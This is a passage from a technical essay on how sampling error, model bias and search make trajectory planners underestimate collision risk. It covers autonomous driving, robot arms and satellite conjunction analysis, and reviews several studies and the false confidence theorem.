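by the same argument that proved the optimiser's curse. A larger sample never makes this bias worse on average. An average over $N+1$ futures is the mean of the $N+1$ averages that each leave one future out, and the minimum of that mean can't be lower than the mean of the separate minimums. The expected minimum therefore rises towards the true one, or at least does not fall, as $N$ grows. In the pedestrian example, the chance of finding an arrival time that scores zero falls from 83% with 30 futures to 25% with 50 and 0.3% with 100.

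### Why rare, severe events suffer most

The standard error of a collision count, as a fraction of the risk it estimates, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

With 100 futures, the error is about as large as the risk itself at $p = 1\%$, and about three times as large at $p = 0.1\%$. When risk includes harm, the error can favour the worse kind of accident. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 10% chance of a scrape with harm 10, and another has a 0.1% chance of a crash with harm 1,000. Each has an expected harm of 1. The scrape almost always appears in a sample of 100 futures, but in 90% of samples the crash does not, and the second manoeuvre's estimated harm is zero. A planner that minimises estimated harm therefore chooses the second manoeuvre about nine times in ten, although with perfect estimates it would have no reason to prefer either.

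CVaR is an imperfect remedy because it depends on bad outcomes, and a small sample contains few of them. At $\sigma = 0.9$ and with ten futures, the sample CVaR is the cost of the worst future drawn. Manoeuvre B had a CVaR of 37 in the earlier example, but estimates from ten futures average only about 30. With a single future, the sample CVaR is that future's cost for any $\sigma$, so it averages 3.7, the manoeuvre's expected cost.

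Unlike the collision count, the sample CVaR is too low on average even for a trajectory fixed in advance. This is because its formula minimises a sample average over the threshold $t$, and the resulting minimum is, on average, below the true one. The planner adds a second optimistic bias when it selects the trajectory with the lowest sample CVaR.

### The pedestrian experiment

Nishimura and colleagues tested how the number of sampled futures affects a planner's choices. In their simulation, a car drives along a straight road while a pedestrian crosses it, walking slowly or quickly with equal probability. In their example scene, the car passes safely behind a quick pedestrian but hits a slow one. They measured danger with a time-to-collision cost, which is not a collision probability. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the car and the pedestrian would soon come very close if both kept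 their current velocities.

The planner controlled only the car's acceleration. It minimised the estimated risk plus a penalty for departing from a steady 14 metres per second. For each plan, it drew a set of pedestrian futures and ran the cross-entropy method for ten rounds. In each round, it scored 100 candidate trajectories, kept the best 30 and centred the next round on their average. It thus compared about 1,000 trajectories, sometimes using only a few futures.

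The baseline combined an ordinary prediction model with a planner that minimised sample CVaR. Across 500 episodes, its plans had a significantly higher true time-to-collision cost when it used fewer than 16 futures. Nishimura and colleagues explain that a small sample underestimates the collision risk, so the planner puts too much weight on keeping to its target speed. Their measurements support this, as the baseline stayed noticeably closer to that speed with fewer than 16 futures at every level of $\sigma$ they tried. In one episode with a single sampled future, the car almost hit the pedestrian.

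The planning experiment shows that using too few futures leads to more dangerous plans, but not how much of the extra danger comes from selection. Both the optimiser's curse and the bias that sample CVaR has before any search would produce this pattern. When Nishimura and colleagues compared risk estimates without a planner, small samples already tended to give values that were too low.

### Training a model to over-represent dangerous futures

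Nishimura and colleagues' method, RAP, changes the prediction model so that dangerous futures appear even in a small sample. They start with a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates possible futures. Its encoder turns the pedestrian's past movement into a bell curve over a few hidden numbers, and its decoder turns each draw from that curve into a possible trajectory. They train this model on ordinary data and then freeze it.

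Next, they train another encoder that also receives the car's planned trajectory and the level $\sigma$. It shifts the bell curve towards draws that the decoder turns into costly futures. If $p$ is the original distribution of futures and $q$ the shifted one, the aim is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[C] = \mathrm{CVaR}_{\sigma}(C) \ \text{ under } p.$$

The planner can then estimate the CVaR under the original forecast by taking a plain average of the cost over futures drawn from $q$. Many distributions satisfy the equation, so training favours one close to $p$. Training also penalises large underestimates of the risk more heavily than large overestimates. In the example scene at $\sigma = 0.95$, the shifted model predicts a slow pedestrian far more often than a quick one, because the slow one is in danger.

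This moves most of the sampling from driving to training. The new encoder learns from CVaR estimates that each use 64, and later 256, futures. Training it took four days and ten hours on one graphics processor, compared with just over six hours for the original model. Most of the CVaR estimates will still miss any future much rarer than one in 256. The shift also depends on the trajectory where the planner's search starts. If the search moves far from that trajectory, the sampled futures may no longer be the dangerous ones for the new path.

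With RAP, the true cost of the plans stayed low no matter how few futures the planner sampled. The car kept slightly less closely to its target speed at higher $\sigma$. Nishimura and colleagues then made the pedestrian 25% slower on average than in the training data, so the planner had a wrong forecast as well as a small sample.

| Prediction model | What the planner minimises | Futures drawn | Pedestrian | True time-to-collision cost |
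|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average cost | 64 | As in training | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| Ordinary | Average cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.44 ± 0.02 |
| Ordinary | CVaR, $\sigma = 0.95$ | 64 | 25% slower | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| RAP, $\sigma = 0.95$ | Average cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.34 ± 0.02 |
| Ordinary | CVaR, $\sigma = 0.95$ | 1 | 25% slower | 0.46 ± 0.02 |
| RAP, $\sigma = 0.95$ | Average cost | 1 | 25% slower | 0.34 ± 0.02 |

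The slower pedestrian nearly doubled the cost for the planner that minimised average cost. With 64 futures, the CVaR planner's cost was only 0.03 higher than RAP's, and the two results overlap within their margins of 0.02. With one future, the CVaR planner did no better than the planner that ignored risk, as expected, because CVaR is then just the cost of that future. RAP's main advantage in this test is therefore that it needs fewer samples. RAP's cost of 0.34 is still about 50% higher than the cost with the pedestrian the model was trained on.

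Nishimura and colleagues caution that RAP may still underestimate the risk when $\sigma$ is close to 1, and that it might be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophes. In their tests on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, small samples from the ordinary model systematically underestimated CVaR, while RAP's estimates were nearly unbiased up to $\sigma = 0.95$. However, no planner used these forecasts, and the new encoder did not receive the car's planned path. In one failure, RAP predicted a danger to the car as if it would drive straight ahead, but the car did not. RAP also forecasts each road user separately, which makes its forecasts too pessimistic because they leave out how people avoid one another.

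### A sampled limit and a proven limit

Too small a sample can also make a chance constraint ineffective. Dawson, Jasour and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles*, compared two ways to limit the probability of collision over a simulated robot arm's whole movement. The arm had to move around obstacles whose positions were uncertain, with standard deviations of 7 to 30 centimetres.

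One method, iterative risk allocation, estimates the collision risk at each step by sampling, then widens the safety margins where the risk looks high and plans again. The other, SCORA, computes an upper bound on that risk. For each obstacle, it finds a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability $1-\epsilon$ and does not touch the robot. The robot can hit the obstacle only if the obstacle extends outside that region, so the collision risk is at most $\epsilon$. SCORA adds these bounds over all obstacles and steps and keeps the total below the limit. Dawson and colleagues then measured each plan's true risk in 100,000 simulated trials.

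| Limit on risk | Method | True risk | Path length (radians of joint movement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ignores uncertainty | 59.16% | 2.35 |
| 1% | Iterative risk allocation | 20.85% | 2.65 |
| 1% | SCORA | 0.48% | 4.56 |
| 10% | Ignores uncertainty | 18.87% | 7.21 |
| 10% | Iterative risk allocation | 9.22% | 7.22 |
| 10% | SCORA | 1.65% | 7.72 |

Under the 1% limit, the sampling method produced plans with about 20 times the permitted risk. Dawson and colleagues attribute this to its sampling strategy, which cannot measure low probabilities accurately. The limit covers ten steps, so an even split allows a 0.1% risk at each. At that risk, a thousand independent samples of a step would include no collisions 37% of the time. In a different task, with a 10% limit, the same method stayed just within the limit.

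The comparison covers only two tasks, and Dawson and colleagues had to adapt the sampling method, which was designed for uncertainty about the robot's own position. The comparison also does not separate sampling error from the planner's tendency to choose plans whose risk it underestimates. An upper bound on risk removes both problems, because if no plan's computed risk is below its true risk, the chosen plan's isn't either. But this guarantee assumes that position errors follow a bell curve of known width. The safer plan was also 72% longer than the sampling method's plan under the 1% limit, and under the 10% limit SCORA used only a sixth of the allowed risk.

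### Getting more from a small sample

Sharma and Singh designed a test that shows how a planner overfits to its sampled futures. Each planner had to find a trajectory with zero estimated risk on its own small sample. The researchers then checked that trajectory against a new set of futures at least a hundred times as large. Collisions still occurred in the new set.

Their own planner, MMD-OPT, chooses its small sample more carefully. It draws 100 futures for each road user, then selects and weights a subset of, for example, five to represent the full hundred as closely as possible. For each selected future, it computes how far a candidate trajectory violates the required clearance, counting safe futures as zero. The risk cost is the maximum mean discrepancy between the distribution of these violations and a distribution concentrated entirely at zero. This distance measure compares whole distributions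 instead of only their averages.

In simulations with one moving obstacle and five futures, MMD-OPT's median collision rate was a third of the rate for planners that minimised the collision count or sample CVaR. With static obstacles that had two likely positions, its worst collision rate was about a fifth of theirs. Sharma and Singh also used 160 recorded scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, with forecasts from a neural network. In lane changes with 25 futures, MMD-OPT's worst collision rate was about half that of the other two methods, but the median was zero for all three.

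The comparison favours MMD-OPT in one respect, because it selects its futures from 100 draws while the other planners use only the small sample. Sharma and Singh gave the other planners the same selected futures on nuScenes, and it did not help them much. This is surprising, because all three risk measures reach zero once a trajectory clears every future in the set. Given the same futures, they should accept essentially the same trajectories, so it is unclear where the remaining advantage comes from. The extra selection step takes only 5 to 8 milliseconds for one obstacle, and makes sense when drawing futures takes less computation than checking many trajectories against them. However well the planner selects, though, a future with a probability of 0.1% will be missing from about 90% of sets of 100 draws.

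In more recent work, the trajectory optimiser uses sampled futures directly. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate ten joint futures for the surrounding traffic with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic trajectories. Their planner adjusts the car's path to reduce a CVaR penalty on the worst 10% of clearance violations. The worst 10% of ten futures is just one, so at each instant it checks, the planner responds only to the worst future in the sample.

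Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a CVaR constraint generally requires many samples. They argue that a few are enough here because vehicles have a limited number of plausible paths and the diffusion model concentrates on the likely ones. On Waymo data, they found collision rates of 1.09%, 0.96% and 1.30% with 5, 10 and 20 sampled futures, respectively. They think five futures leave out some possibilities and twenty include extreme cases that distort the plan.

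These results are weak evidence that ten futures are enough to capture rare dangers. The test counts a collision only if the plan conflicts with what the other vehicles did in the recording, and each scene has only one recorded future, usually an ordinary one. A planner that ignored every unlikely future could still score well. If a dangerous future has a probability of 1%, ten draws miss it 90% of the time, and a model that concentrates on likely paths may miss it more often. Meng and colleagues list limited diversity among the sampled trajectories as a weakness in some scenes.

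Meng and colleagues' planner had a collision rate of 0.96% on the Waymo data, compared with 3.71% for DIPP, an earlier system that plans against a single predicted future. But the sampled futures explain only part of this difference. When they were replaced with a simple forecast in which every vehicle keeps its current speed and rate of turn, the collision rate rose to 1.86%, still about half of DIPP's. When Meng and colleagues kept the sampled futures but removed the neural network's initial plan, from which the optimisation starts, the rate rose to 4.61%.

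## How the search finds what the models get wrong

Drawing more futures removes only one kind of error from a risk estimate. The estimated risk of a trajectory has three parts:

$$\hat r_N(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + e_N(\tau).$$

Here $r$ is the true risk, $e_N$ is the random error from sampling $N$ futures, and $b$ is the systematic error that would remain with infinitely many futures. The models cause $b$, for example when the perception software misses someone or the prediction model gives a future the wrong probability. The same error recurs whenever a car with the same software meets the same situation. With enough sampled futures, the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest $r + b$, which can be low because $b$ is strongly negative.

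More samples can make a wrong choice more frequent. Suppose manoeuvre B has a 3% collision risk at the parked van, but 2.5 percentage points of it come from a person the models leave out. The forecast risk is then 0.5% for B and, correctly, 1% for A. With 100 sampled futures per manoeuvre, B has the lower collision count in 47% of planning cycles. This rises to 88% with 1,000 futures and to practically all cycles with 10,000.

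### From sparse data to a low estimate

Prediction models and learned scorers learn mainly from recorded or simulated drives, few of which come close to a collision. They therefore have the least data for the states where a good risk estimate matters most. A model still returns a number for a trajectory unlike any in its data, but its training does little to determine that number. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) illustrates this with several curves that fit the same training points but make arbitrary predictions beyond them.

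Some of these extrapolated risks are too high and others too low. The planner rejects trajectories whose risk looks high, so overestimates at worst delay the vehicle. But it keeps trajectories whose risk looks low, including those with underestimated risk.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 candidates. Of these, 950 resemble the training data, have a true risk of 1%, and have estimates with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The other 50 are unfamiliar and have a true risk of 4%. Their estimates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 8%, so they are right on average. If all the errors are independent, the lowest estimate belongs to an unfamiliar candidate about 99% of the time, and the lowest of those 50 estimates averages 0.16%. When the planner picks an unfamiliar candidate, the vehicle runs a 4% risk even though 950 candidates had a risk of 1%. The estimates for the whole list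 are still off by less than 0.2 points on average, so a test of average accuracy would reveal little of the problem.

Assuming that the errors are independent exaggerates how often the planner chooses an unfamiliar manoeuvre. If the 50 unfamiliar candidates all share one error, their common estimate beats the familiar ones only about 8% of the time. But a systematic error like this recurs in the same place and traffic. On streets where it makes the risk look low, every car with that software will choose an unfamiliar manoeuvre on every visit.

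Henaff and colleagues note that a system corrects these errors if it keeps learning while it acts. It visits the states that its model wrongly rates as attractive, observes what happens, and updates the model. If it learns only from a fixed set of recordings, the errors persist. For a road vehicle, visiting those wrongly rated states may mean a near miss or a collision.

### Three errors at the parked van

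A pedestrian hidden behind the van is missing from the vehicle's list of objects, so the prediction model forecasts no movement for her and no sampled future includes her. Every detected road user raises the estimated risk of nearby trajectories, while the hidden patch of road adds nothing to the estimate. A planner that treats undetected space as free space therefore tends to steer the car away from the people it has detected and towards the part of the street hidden from its sensors. The same thing happens if the pedestrian is in clear view of the cameras but the perception software fails to recognise her.

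In the second case, the planner considers pulling out round the van ahead of it while a car is coming the other way. Some prediction models forecast how other road users will respond to each candidate trajectory. In recorded traffic, oncoming drivers usually let the other car finish its pass, partly because human drivers mostly pull out when the gap is large. Suppose the recordings include only gaps of five seconds or more, and the collision risk in them rises from 0.6% at eight seconds to 1.2% at five. A model that extends this trend in a straight line predicts 1.8% at two seconds. The true risk might be 15%, because the oncoming driver has hardly any time to react and brake. The predicted risk satisfies a chance constraint of 2%, so a planner that saves time where it can will take the two-second gap.

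Learned scorers can acquire a similar error from their training labels. *iPad* (2025) describes a driving planner of that name, whose scorer learns from simulated replays of recorded traffic. In a replay, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If an oncoming driver slowed to let the human driver out, she also slows in the replay, even for a candidate that pulls out much more abruptly, and that candidate is labelled safe. Replays can also make a safe candidate look dangerous, because the recorded drivers don't brake to avoid it.

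The third case is a manoeuvre that no driver in the training data performed. Suppose they all passed parked vans at between 15 and 30 km/h. Within that range, the risk falls from 1.6% at 15 km/h to 1.0% at 30, because a faster pass leaves less time for someone to step out. Extended in a straight line, the trend gives 0.2% at 50 km/h. But at that speed the car could no longer stop for a pedestrian, and the true risk might be 5%. Neural networks don't necessarily extrapolate in a straight line, and a different network might put the risk at 50 km/h far too high. The planner would then not choose the fast pass, and nobody would notice the error.

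### Exploiting an error without intending to

Researchers often say that a planner "exploits" the errors in its model, meaning that the search makes underestimates of risk more common among the chosen trajectories than among the candidates. The word suggests intent, but a planner that minimises risk does not represent the difference between estimated and true risk.

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Two of its variants describe different ways a risk estimate can fail. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the true quantity plus noise, so selecting on the measure also selects for favourable noise. This is the optimiser's curse as Smith and Winkler described it. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the measure and the true quantity no longer holds at extreme values of the measure. The fast pass is an example, because speed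 and safety went together in the training data but not at 50 km/h. Searching harder then does harm because it moves the car further into the region where the relationship fails.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, state when further search stops improving plans and starts making them worse, for a planner that samples many plans and gives more weight to those with higher scores. As the planner puts more weight on the top scorers, the average true value of the plans it favours rises as long as scores and true values are positively correlated among those plans, and falls once that correlation turns negative. A scorer that ranks typical plans well can still reach this point, because the relevant correlation is measured among the plans the planner favours.

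They also bound the damage. Let $\sigma_e$ be the spread of the scorer's errors across $N$ sampled plans. If the planner follows only the plan with the best score, its real advantage over an average plan can fall short of the computed advantage by up to

$$\sigma_e \sqrt{N-1}.$$

With 256 plans, the worst-case shortfall is 16 standard deviations. It occurs when the scorer is equally accurate on every plan except one, which it badly overrates, and the planner picks that one. If the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and bell-shaped, the expected shortfall is only about 2.8 standard deviations.

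Bakshi and Bose tested this on simulated robots, not vehicles. At each step, their planner sampled 256 plans around the actions of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. It scored the plans with a neural network trained on pairs of clips in which a labeller had marked the better clip. The planner predicted each plan's outcome with the simulator itself, so any harm from the search had to come from the scoring network.

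In one task, the planner had to open a drawer. When it used the true reward as its score, it earned 1,090 points, compared with 898 for the imitating policy alone, so search helped when the scores were right. Bakshi and Bose then labelled 300 pairs by hand, and their labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. With the scorer trained on these labels, a gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but a harder search failed to open it in any of 20 runs.

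More labels helped only in some tasks. With 2,000 computer-generated labels, a harder search raised the drawer score from 899 to 948 but lowered the score in a plate-sliding task from 977 to 319. In a separate test, the robot sampled several actions and executed the one with the best score. With a scorer trained on 500 labelled pairs, choosing among 16 or more actions this way did worse than taking a single noisy action.

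In one simulated walking robot, harder search also reduced performance when the planner used the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls. A decline under harder search therefore does not by itself prove that a scorer's errors are to blame. On the drawer, the run with the true reward rules out short lookahead as the cause.

### A highway experiment from 2019

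Henaff and colleagues gave an early demonstration in driving. They trained a model on 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from a stretch of Interstate 80 in California, which contained 5,596 car trajectories. The model predicted how the scene around a car would change in response to the car's acceleration and steering. They then trained a driving policy entirely inside this model. The policy was a neural network that output acceleration and steering directly, and gradient descent adjusted it to lower a predicted cost based on closeness to other cars and overlap with lane markings.

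This search happens during training, whereas a planner searches while the car drives. In both cases, an optimiser looks for actions that a learned model rates favourably.

Henaff and colleagues trained one policy on this cost alone and another with an added uncertainty term. To compute the term, they switched off random parts of the prediction network several times and measured how much its predictions varied. The predictions tend to vary more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. They tested both policies among recorded cars, counting a run as a success if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

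| Policy | Predicted cost | Model uncertainty | Mean distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the uncertainty term | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| With the uncertainty term | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

The policy without the term had less than half the predicted cost of the policy with it, but it failed in every run. A car that kept its speed and direction travelled 87.3 metres on average and succeeded in 16.2% of runs. Optimising against the model therefore gave worse driving than no control at all, which fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The very high model uncertainty shows that the policy had led the car into states for which the model had no useful data.

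Better coverage of random outcomes did not solve the problem. Henaff and colleagues also trained a policy without the uncertainty term, using a version of the model that samples different possible futures. The policy travelled 17.1 metres on average and never reached the end. Sampling represents aleatory uncertainty, but these failures came from epistemic uncertainty about states the model had not seen.

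The other cars in the test did not react to the controlled car, which probably made the task harder for both policies. The predicted cost was not a collision probability, and it does not show how far the true cost exceeded the prediction. But the policy had a very low predicted cost and crashed quickly in every run, which is hard to explain unless it exploited the model's errors. Later work has replaced this technique with others, including ensembles.

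### Learned scorers that choose among their own candidates

Several recent tests measure how well learned scorers choose among trajectories proposed by another network. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), the selected trajectories scored 93 to 95 out of 100 on a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort, while the best candidates in the same sets scored 97 to nearly 100. The gap ranged from 3.7 to 5.6 points across versions of the system. Li and colleagues cite a similarly substantial gap on nuPlan, a dataset and simulator of real-world driving.

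Adding a screening step to the system in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* raised the best available score by 2.8 points but the selected trajectory's score by only 1.5, which widened the gap between them. The paper also compares two scorers from different training stages on identical sets of candidates. The first-stage scorer chose better among the initial proposals (94.42 points against 93.86), while the second-stage scorer chose better among trajectories that the system had refined further (94.72 against 93.53). This is consistent with scorers being most accurate on the kind of candidates they were trained on.

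These gaps are regret in Berman and colleagues' terms, because the system fails to pick its best candidate. They do not show that the scorer overrated the chosen candidate, which would require comparing that candidate's predicted and achieved scores. A scorer could misrank candidates while underrating all of them.

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the search exploits the model's errors. Its method, TOAD, starts from an existing planner's chosen trajectory and searches for a better one with the cross-entropy method. In each round, a learned scorer rates 64 variations of the acceleration and turning rate, and TOAD keeps the best eight. The search can therefore reach trajectories that no generator proposed.

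The outcome depended on how the scorer was trained. Scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories ranked those trajectories well but were much less accurate on others, and searching with them produced worse driving than the original planner did without search. Searching with a scorer trained on freely generated trajectories improved the driving. As with Bakshi and Bose's robots, success on a standard ranking test did not show whether a scorer would remain reliable when used in a search.

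With the better scorer, TOAD improved all seven planners that Xu and colleagues tried. On the harder of their two main benchmarks, the weakest planner rose from 34.7 to 49.8 points and the strongest from 54.6 to 56.3. The weakest planner's sub-score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 83.6 to 93.0 in the benchmark's second stage. A search that maximises an imperfect score can therefore make driving safer, at least under some restrictions. TOAD starts from a trajectory selected by a competent planner and penalises departures from it. Xu and colleagues restricted the search this way because a wider one could drift towards trajectories to which the scorer gives high but unreliable scores.

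TOAD also never returns a trajectory that the scorer rates below the original one, apart from a correction for comfort. The driving can still get worse, because the scorer's rating is only an estimate. For one planner on the easier benchmark, the total score rose from 86.9 to 89.0 because the car made more progress, but the sub-score for avoiding collisions fell from 98.8 to 98.4 and the sub-score for staying on the road fell from 99.5 to 98.6. These declines do not necessarily come from errors in the scorer, because the benchmark itself rewards progress as well as safety.

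These benchmarks can also miss the scorer's errors if its training labels and the final evaluation both come from replays in which other road users don't react. A trajectory that is safe only because a recorded driver happened to slow down would then get a high score from both the scorer and the benchmark. Xu and colleagues also report an improvement for one planner in HUGSIM, a simulator in which the car's own actions change what it encounters next.

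*CLOVER* (2026) warns that directly maximising an imperfect learned driving score can exploit the scorer's errors. It therefore trains its trajectory generator towards several high-scoring proposals at once and adds terms that limit how much the generator changes.

### Evidence that points the other way

Younger's *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* found little sign that planners that follow gradients through a learned model exploit its errors more than planners that sample, though this might be expected if exploitation grows with the power of the search. The planners overestimated their return by similar amounts at the shortest planning horizon and at both longer ones, by 2.20 to 2.44 points at 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. The main gradient-based planner, which starts from a sampled plan, was never clearly more optimistic than the samplers,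 but a version without the sampled start was the most optimistic of all at both longer horizons.

Return in these tasks is the reward for moving a simulated robot to a series of goals, not a measure of collision risk. Younger also examined a learned safety estimate. A network predicted the robot's distance from the nearest hazard, and the planner tried to keep that distance above a margin. A violation followed within the planning horizon about once in 2,000 steps when the plan met this condition, and about once in 30 when it did not. Most violations followed plans that the model had predicted to be unsafe. If the planners had mainly exploited errors in the safety estimate, most violations would have followed plans that looked safe.

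The training data probably explain part of this result. A planner is less likely to find a dangerous state that looks safe when the data cover dangerous states well. These data included many violations, and on the harder task only 329 of 3,442 recorded runs lasted their full length without one. Henaff and colleagues' recordings, by contrast, were of ordinary highway traffic, and the human trajectories in their test set contained no collisions.

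Younger also varied the amount of search. On one task, the cross-entropy planner violated the safety rules in 18% of runs with 512 sampled sequences per round and in 26% with 128 times as many. Another sampling planner's rates were 23% and 24%. On the second task, the extra sequences made little difference to either planner. Each figure comes from 120 runs, so even the rise from 18% to 26% could be due to chance.

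Another challenge comes from planners given perfect forecasts. If search did harm mainly by exploiting wrong predictions, correct predictions should remove most of that harm. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested this in simulation by replacing several planners' forecasts with what the other road users would really do. In one scene, a car and a pedestrian are crossing an intersection at the same time, and a planner called DTPP hits the pedestrian when it has perfect predictions but avoids her when it uses its own noisy and inaccurate ones.

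The table gives overall driving scores out of 100 in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. Val14 is a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes, and interPlan has 80 difficult ones, with hazards such as jaywalkers and parked vehicles in the way.

| Planner | Val14, own predictions | Val14, perfect predictions | interPlan, own predictions | interPlan, perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 37.27 | 25.12 |
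| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 4.10 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 21.26 | 19.00 |
| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 21.25 | 12.90 |

Perfect predictions made little difference to three of the four planners in ordinary scenes, and they lowered every score in difficult scenes. Removing predictions usually lowered the scores too, so the planners made some use of them. On interPlan, DTPP had significantly fewer collisions with perfect predictions, even though its overall score fell, while DIPP did worse on collisions.

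These results show that a correct forecast does not guarantee a correct risk estimate. DTPP ranks trajectories with a learned cost function that was trained on the planner's own forecasts. Perfect forecasts may be unfamiliar inputs to that function, so replacing the planner's forecasts with them may remove the forecasting errors but introduce errors in the cost. Distelzweig and colleagues deliberately do not attribute the failures to any particular component, but they show that many of the planners proposed poor trajectories. A planner with only poor candidates will choose a poor one however accurate its estimates are.

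Their own planner generates trajectories by fixed rules and scores them with a formula that includes a collision check. Going from 15 candidates to 60 raised its interPlan score from 42.00 to 63.66, because the additional candidates included lane changes that the difficult scenes required. On Val14, where the original candidates were usually good enough, the score fell from 92.28 to 91.60. This small loss is consistent with a larger search finding more errors in the scoring formula, but Distelzweig and colleagues do not test that explanation.

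### What a wrong prediction in a crash can prove

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that prediction errors are frequent and can mislead a planner into unsafe decisions. Many are harmless, such as a wrong forecast for a car that is driving away. Farid and colleagues therefore built a monitor that calculates how much a prediction error changes the cost of the vehicle's plan and raises an alarm only when the change matters.

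A manufacturer or regulator that attributes a crash to a wrong prediction has not shown that selection contributed to it. A vehicle with only one candidate trajectory would also crash if its forecast missed a pedestrian. Selection contributed only if the error made the chosen trajectory look better than one the planner would otherwise have taken. At the parked van, investigators would have to show that the car would have chosen the slow pass if it had estimated the risk of the wide one correctly. They would need the estimates for the rejected trajectories as well as for the chosen one.

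Crashes are also a biased sample of predictions. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 99% probability that an oncoming driver will wait, and the car collides whenever she does not. The most likely forecast was wrong in every collision, yet the 99% probability was accurate. Examining only the collisions would make the model look far too optimistic. To detect selection, researchers have to compare estimated and actual risk over many chosen trajectories, including the great majority that ended safely.

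The Santa Monica collision involved a double-parked SUV, and a planner may well mistake the hidden road behind one for free road. But the location does not show whether the car had a safer alternative, or whether its planner rejected one because of an error in its estimates.

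## When more uncertainty lowers the computed risk

The formula a planner uses can also make it underestimate the risk from a road user it has detected. As uncertainty about the road user's position grows, the computed collision probability first rises and then falls, so a worse measurement can make the encounter look safer. Satellite engineers call this probability dilution. It matters to them because they often decide whether to move a spacecraft by comparing one computed probability with a threshold.

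### Why the probability falls

Suppose two satellites are about to pass close to each other, which operators call a conjunction. They pass so fast that only their separation in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion matters. Let $D$ be the estimated distance between their centres at the closest point and $R$ the sum of their radii. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the error in their relative position, assumed equal in every direction. The collision probability is the share of a two-dimensional bell curve that falls inside a disc of radius $R$, just as for a robot and a pedestrian.

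If $S$ is large beside $R$, the height of the curve hardly varies across the disc, and the probability is roughly the disc's area times that height:

$$p \approx \pi R^2 \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi S^2}\, e^{-D^2/2S^2} = \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\, e^{-D^2/2S^2}.$$

*Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (2026) credits this constant-density approximation to Alfriend and Akella and calls it useful for designing avoidance manoeuvres.

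Increasing $S$ makes the exponential grow, because a wider curve reaches further out to the disc, but it shrinks the fraction in front, because the same total probability covers a larger area. The first effect is larger until $S = D/\sqrt{2}$, where the probability peaks at about $0.37\,R^2/D^2$. After that the probability falls, and each doubling of $S$ eventually cuts it to a quarter.

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) work through a case in which the estimated miss distance is five times the combined radius $R$. The computed collision probability is 0.0021 when the position uncertainty $S$ is $1.6R$ and 0.0147, close to its peak, at $3.5R$. It then falls to 0.0012 at $20R$ and 0.00002 at $160R$. The satellites and the estimated distance between them stay the same, yet the least precise data give a risk about 750 times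 lower than the peak. The same fall occurs with other error distributions and collision-region shapes, because any region of limited size contains little of the probability once the possible positions are spread widely enough.

### Collisions that the threshold can't detect

The computed probability is highest when the best estimate puts the satellites on a direct collision course, with $D = 0$. When $S = 10R$, even that case gives only 0.5%. An analyst with data of this quality will therefore always compute at least 99.5% confidence that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that $S/R$ is usually above ten, because position errors are typically hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across.

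Operators know this and act on much smaller probabilities. NASA's conjunction assessment programme, as Balch and colleagues describe it, monitored every encounter with a collision probability above one in ten million and treated those above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) still describes Foster's method, the programme's standard calculation, as fundamental to the programme.

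Balch and colleagues calculated how often the high-risk threshold would detect two satellites that really are going to collide head-on. The true miss distance is then zero, but measurement error makes the estimated one larger. For $S$ well above $R$, the share of such collisions whose computed probability stays below a threshold $\varepsilon$ works out as

$$P(\text{missed}) \approx 2\varepsilon\,\frac{S^2}{R^2},$$

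up to a maximum of 1. With $\varepsilon = 4.4$ in 10,000, the threshold detects 91% of head-on collisions at $S = 10R$ and 65% at $S = 20R$. Above about $34R$ it detects none. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the uncertainty has to fall below 170 metres before any collision can register as high risk.

A stricter threshold only raises the uncertainty at which detection fails. By the same formula, a threshold of one in 10,000 misses 8% of head-on collisions at $S = 20R$ and all of them above about $71R$. Real position errors also differ by direction, which changes the detection rate. Balch and colleagues conclude that an operator who wants a constant detection rate would need a different threshold for every encounter.

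### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace these misses to a general property of probability. Their theorem applies when an analyst uses a probability density to describe a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true distance between two satellites. For any confidence level below 100%, say 99.9%, and any frequency below 100%, say 99%, there is a false statement about the quantity that the analyst will believe with at least that confidence in at least that share of repeated measurements.

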